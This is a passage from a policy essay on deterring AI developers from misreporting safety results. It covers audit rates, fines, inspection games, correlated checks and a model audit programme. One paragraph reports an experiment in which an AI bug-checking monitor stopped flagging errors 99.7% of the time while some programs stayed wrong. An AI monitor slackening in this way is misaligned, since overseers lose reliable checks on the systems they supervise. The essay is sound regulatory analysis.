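In their simplest example, half the population is of a low type and half of a high type. A low report earns 1, a high report earns 2, and the penalty for a false high report is 4. A low type that lies earns 2 − 4p on average, where p is the probability that a high report is audited, and one that reports honestly earns 1. Honesty is therefore better if p is above one quarter. Below that, every low type lies, and at exactly one quarter the low types are indifferent.

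The authority's payoff jumps at this point. If each audit costs 1, the payoff is 0.24 at an audit rate of 24% and 1.87 at 26%. Setting the rate slightly too low reduces the payoff far more than setting it slightly too high, so a regulator that can only guess at a developer's gain should set the rate somewhat above its best estimate of this point. In practice the jump would be less abrupt, because developers have different gains and wouldn't all change their minds at the same audit rate.

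Das and colleagues, like Townsend, assume that an audit always exposes a false report, and they leave imperfect verification to future work. If every lie had the same 64% chance of detection, their results would still hold with the penalty multiplied by 0.64. But small lies are harder to detect. Even if nobody alters the answers, the 1,200-question test catches a 93% model nine times out of ten and a 94% model about half the time. If each developer gains €100 million by passing, the audit rate needed is 19% for the first and 33% for the second. In their model the types with the lowest honest payments lie, whereas with a real test the developers most tempted to lie are those that only just miss the pass mark.

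### More audits for claims that earn more

In the model, the audit rate needed to deter a lie rises with the payment for it, unless the penalty rises in proportion. Das and colleagues simulated up to 200 types, with a penalty that exceeded the payment by a fixed amount, and found that the best policies audited high reports most.

With a bare pass mark, by contrast, a developer earns no more for claiming 99% than for claiming 95%. If claims of 95% were audited more often than higher ones, liars would claim 96% instead. Das and colleagues find that spreading audits evenly over all accepted claims best reduces the temptation to lie here.

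Rewards for high scores change that. The auction proposed by Bornstein and colleagues gives an extra reward to the more compliant model in each pair. Suppose the reward is worth €50 million. If a developer claims 99% for a 93% model and wins, it gains €150 million, and the audit rate needed to deter it rises from 26% to 39%. An honest developer with a 95% model now has a reason to lie as well, but it would gain only €50 million, so an audit rate of 13% is enough to deter it. The regulator could withhold the reward until the winner has passed a deep audit. Every winner would then be audited, and a losing developer would gain nothing from having exaggerated beyond the pass mark.

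A regulator should commit to an audit rate rather than a fixed number of audits. Suppose six developers make one claim each, and only the four whose models meet the standard claim 95%. One audit a year gives each of those four claims a 25% chance of being checked, which is close to enough to deter lying. If the other two developers also claim 95%, the chance falls to 17%, so developers have more reason to lie when others do. Das and colleagues prove more generally that, below a certain budget, everyone claiming the highest type is a stable outcome however the authority allocates its audits. The budget must therefore cover the claims that developers would make if they all lied.

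### Capped and uncertain fines

A cap on fines limits the gain that a regulator can deter. With a maximum fine of €600 million and a detection probability of 64%, auditing every claim would deter gains of up to €384 million. California's cap of $1 million under SB 53 couldn't deter a gain of €100 million even if the state detected every false claim, so deterrence would have to come from other laws and the risk to the developer's reputation.

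Developers also seldom expect the maximum fine. If a developer expects a fine of €150 million, an audit costs it €96 million on average if it lies, and lying pays even when an audit is certain. If it expects a court to cancel the €600 million fine half the time, the audit rate needed doubles to 52%. A €600 million fine paid after five years is worth about €373 million today to a company that discounts the future at 10% a year, which raises the rate needed to 42%.

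An uncertain fine will deter a risk-averse company more than its expected value suggests. It may deter a start-up close to bankruptcy less, because the start-up can't lose more than it has.

Making a developer give up its gain helps most when fines are low. If the regulator could recover the €100 million gain as well as fining the developer €150 million, an audit rate of 63% would deter the lie, which no audit rate could do with that fine alone. With the full fine of €600 million, recovering the gain lowers the audit rate needed only from 26% to 22%.

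Das and colleagues prove that a regulator can raise penalties and reduce audits in proportion without changing anyone's incentive to lie. Where fines can be raised, this argues for high fines because they save money on audits, but only if the regulator rarely punishes honest developers and continues to audit.

### When the regulator can't commit

If a promise to audit 26% of claims makes every developer honest, each audit costs money and finds no false claims. The regulator is then tempted to skip audits, and developers can foresee this.

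Economists call the resulting contest an inspection game. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, describe a version by the political scientist George Tsebelis. An offender gains g from a crime and loses p if an inspector catches it, and an inspection costs k and earns the inspector r if it uncovers a crime. If the inspector always checked, nobody would offend and checking would be pointless, while if the inspector never checked, everybody would offend. The only stable outcome is for both to act at random, each with the probability that leaves the other indifferent:

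- the offender commits the crime with probability k/r
- the inspector inspects with probability g/p

The punishment p appears only in the second formula, so a higher punishment leads to fewer inspections and leaves the crime rate unchanged.

In the running example, suppose an audit costs the regulator €3 million and the regulator values catching a false claim at €30 million. With a detection probability of 64%, auditing is worthwhile only if at least 16% of claims are false. In the stable outcome, developers therefore lie 16% of the time and the regulator audits 26% of claims. If the legislature doubles the fine, the audit rate falls to 13% and developers still lie as often as before. To reduce lying, the legislature would have to make audits cheaper or give the regulator more reason to catch false claims. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the "strategic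 incentive effect": each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour.

People don't behave quite as this theory predicts. Rauhut and Junker had 196 people play the game for money in a laboratory in Leipzig. Some could steal from one another, which gained the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. Others could pay 5 points to inspect a possible thief and earn 10 for catching one. Each person played 15 rounds with a punishment of 6 points and 15 with a punishment of 25. In theory, the higher punishment should have reduced inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. Instead, both fell, and the effect on theft was stronger. Rauhut's own analysis of the experiment, *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009), also found that the players learned only slowly.

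Higher fines would therefore probably reduce false claims somewhat, even if the regulator responded by auditing less. But a regulator shouldn't count on this effect, because a company with lawyers and a large gain at stake may calculate more carefully than participants in a laboratory experiment.

A recent experiment with AI models shows how far inspection can decline. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trained one language model to write programs and another to find bugs in them. Under one fixed set of rewards, the first model improved, and the second then had little to gain from checking. At one point it flagged nothing in 99.7% of cases, although some programs were still wrong. A regulator's staff have duties and professional pride that a model in training lacks, but after three years of audits that found nothing, a finance ministry might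 well conclude that there is little to gain from more.

*Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, an economic analysis of delegated monitoring, finds that raising the expected punishment can reduce deterrence when an authority sees only how many offenders its agent, such as an auditor, detects. The authority can't tell whether few detections mean few offenders or little monitoring, and with a higher punishment it may no longer be able to get the agent to monitor as intensively. Paying auditors mainly for the violations they find is therefore risky. The reforms in Gujarat avoided this risk by paying auditors for accurate readings, whether or not a plant was over the limit.

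### Publish the rate, hide the draw

The regulator can escape the inspection game by committing itself to an audit rate. The law could set a minimum rate, reserve the money for it and require a public lottery, so that officials couldn't quietly skip an audit they expected to find nothing.

Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse the value of such a commitment in *Governing AI Forgetting*. They study companies that must remove people's personal data from trained models, which makes the models slightly worse, and an auditor that decides how many tests to run. If the auditor announces the number first, the company takes it into account when deciding how well to comply. If the number is secret, it can't influence compliance, so the auditor only weighs the fines it expects against the cost of the tests. They prove that announcing the number is more cost-effective, and in their simulations the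 company is better off as well. They also find that an auditor that keeps the number secret stops testing if a test costs too much relative to the fine.

The regulator should announce how much it audits, but not when. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a company that reports a score in each of 12 rounds, four of which the regulator audits. The company wanted to exaggerate its score by five percentage points. When it knew which rounds would be audited, it told the truth in those, exaggerated in the other eight, and was never caught. When the dates were random and private, the regulator caught the company in all 30 simulated runs, usually within the first few rounds. Guessing the dates didn't help the company, which isn't surprising, since there are 495 ways to choose four rounds out of 12. A company that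 exaggerated in only one round would still escape two times in three.

Burnat and Davidson also test a company that bases its report on fewer cases. The simulated regulator objects only if the reported score differs from the true one by more than the margin of error, which is wider for a smaller sample. At a score near 95%, the margin is about 1.4 points for 1,000 test questions and 4.3 points for 100, so a developer that overstates its refusal rate by two points would draw an objection with 1,000 questions but not with 100. In the simulation, requiring a sample of at least 500 exposed the company at the first audit, though it would also flag a company with an honest reason for a small sample.

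An escalation rule also helped. The regulator started with two audits and, once it saw a suspicious gap, audited every later round. This halved the misreporting in unaudited rounds compared with four evenly spaced audits, but it used eight audits. When the company knew the dates of the first two audits, it told the truth in both, and the escalation never began. All of these simulations assume that the auditor learns the true score exactly and that companies follow fixed rules, so they show how a schedule can fail but not how often real companies would exploit it.

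### The four instruments compared

| | What it exposes | What it misses | Cost | Main way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API tests | A refusal rate below the claim and, with ordinary accounts, special treatment of the regulator | Unreported test runs, training methods and most very rare failures | Low: mainly writing and grading 1,200 fresh questions | Recognising the regulator's questions or accounts and altering the answers |
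| Access to the weights | How the model behaves when the developer can't alter its answers, including very rare failures | Filters, system prompts and routing, unless the regulator gets these too | About $24 to $100 an hour for computing, plus secure premises | Handing over a safer model than the one customers use |
| Third-party auditors | Contrary internal results, unreported tests and changes made just before a test | Facts that nobody recorded or that the company hid well | About $3 million a year for a team of six | Choosing a lenient auditor or keeping a second set of records |
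| Legal liability | Documents that a court can demand and facts that employees report | Honest mistakes, under laws that require intent | Years of legal work for each contested case | Making vague claims and avoiding tests that could give a bad result |

API tests are cheap enough to run on every claim. Audits and access to the weights cost more and are more intrusive, so they suit a random sample of claims and cases where the regulator already suspects a misreport. Liability has little effect on its own, because someone usually has to discover the misreport first. But it supplies the penalty, F, in the deterrence condition. Without it, the regulator could use the other three checks only to decide which models to reject.

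### Checks that share a weakness

Combining checks raises the probability of detection, but often by less than it would if the checks failed independently. If two checks each catch a liar 64% of the time and fail independently, both miss 13% of the time (0.36 × 0.36), so together they catch 87% of liars.

Now suppose that both checks draw on the same pool of questions, and that in 30% of cases the developer has obtained a copy. Both checks fail in those cases, so each must catch 91% of liars in the remaining cases to catch 64% overall. Together they catch 69% overall, and adding more checks from the same pool could not raise that above 70%.

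This mistake could lead a regulator to audit too rarely to deter lying. A regulator relying on the 87% figure might audit one claim in five, expecting a liar to lose €104 million on average. The true average loss would be €83 million, less than the €100 million gained by lying.

Repeating an audit raises the same problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) gives an example in which one audit has a 32% chance of detecting a violation and three have a 68.6% chance. The second figure is correct if the audits fail for unrelated reasons. If the first audit failed because the company had deleted the records, the next two would fail as well, and the chance would still be 32%. Lin and colleagues use the same kind of formula for repeated tests of one model, but acknowledge that the errors may be correlated, in which case additional tests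 would add less.

The correct formula for two checks is

d₁ + (1 − d₁) × d₂′

where d₂′ is the second check's chance of catching the developers that the first one missed. A regulator should therefore choose the second check for its performance in those cases, even if another check does better on average. Suppose the developer beats an API test by recognising the regulator's accounts. More questions from the same accounts would be nearly useless, but a test of the weights on the regulator's own machines doesn't depend on accounts at all. If it caught 90% of the developers that had passed the first check, the two together would catch 96%.

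The regulator can look for weaknesses that the checks share by asking what a developer would need to defeat each one. For example, two tests may use the same automatic grader and miss the same half-finished recipes. A hash check and an inspection of the weights may both depend on a reference file that the developer supplied. A records audit and staff interviews may both fail if one manager decides what the auditors see.

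### A programme for one developer

For the developer of version 4.2, the checks could fit together as follows, if it makes about four claims a year.

1. **Before the test.** The developer registers its claim in the fixed form, deposits the weights, system prompt and filters in escrow, and preserves its test records, so that a later audit can still examine them.

2. **Routine tests for every claim.** The regulator sends 1,200 fresh questions through ordinary accounts and then the same questions through the audit API. It grades both sets and compares them. Every month it also checks that customers are still getting the registered model. If the developer's own results are part of the evidence, they must meet a minimum sample size.

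3. **Random deep audits.** After each claim the regulator holds a draw that gives a one-in-three chance of a deep audit. Auditors then search the test database, interview staff and run the deposited weights. Each draw is independent of the earlier ones. If the regulator promised exactly one deep audit a year, a developer that had its audit in February could lie safely until December.

4. **Escalation.** Certain findings lead to further checks whatever the result of the draw:

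| Finding | Next step |
|---|---|
| 73 or more harmful answers out of 1,200 | Repeat the test with fresh questions, and reject the claim if the model fails again |
| More refusals in the audit than for customers, significant at the 5% level | Repeat the comparison from new accounts and ask for the filter code and server logs |
| The same imbalance, significant at the one-in-a-thousand level | Test the deposited weights and open formal proceedings |
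| Two identity alarms in a row | Ask the developer what has changed and inspect the servers |
| Missing test records or a credible report from an employee | Carry out a deep audit |
| A confirmed misreport | Impose the fine and audit every claim for the next two years |

The regulator should set the rate of deep audits as if the routine tests caught nobody, because the developer most tempted to lie is one that has found a way past them. If a deep audit detects 64% of such lies, a rate of 26% is just enough to deter them. A rate of one in three leaves some margin, since it would still deter the lie if the gain were €128 million or if deep audits detected only 50%. At that rate, the regulator would carry out one or two deep audits in a typical year and none in about one year in five. In the EU, the regulator would first need a clearer legal basis for auditing at random.

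A developer that knows the triggers can try to stay just below them, for instance by altering enough answers to finish with 72 harmful ones. The draw covers this case because it doesn't depend on the test result.

The least certain number in the programme is the probability that a deep audit detects a violation, which nobody has measured for AI developers. The regulator can estimate it by paying a team to try to get a 93% model past the auditors, without telling the auditors which claims are false. Agarwal and colleagues cite work by the economist Rahman showing that occasional planted violations can also keep a monitor honest, so the exercise would give auditors a reason to look carefully even when most developers comply.

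The team should be free to attack the whole programme at once, so that the result reflects any weakness the checks share. It would need many attempts. If it made only ten false claims and the auditors caught seven, the true detection probability could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. At 35%, the regulator would have to audit nearly half of all claims, so it should start with a rate above one in three and lower it as the evidence improves.
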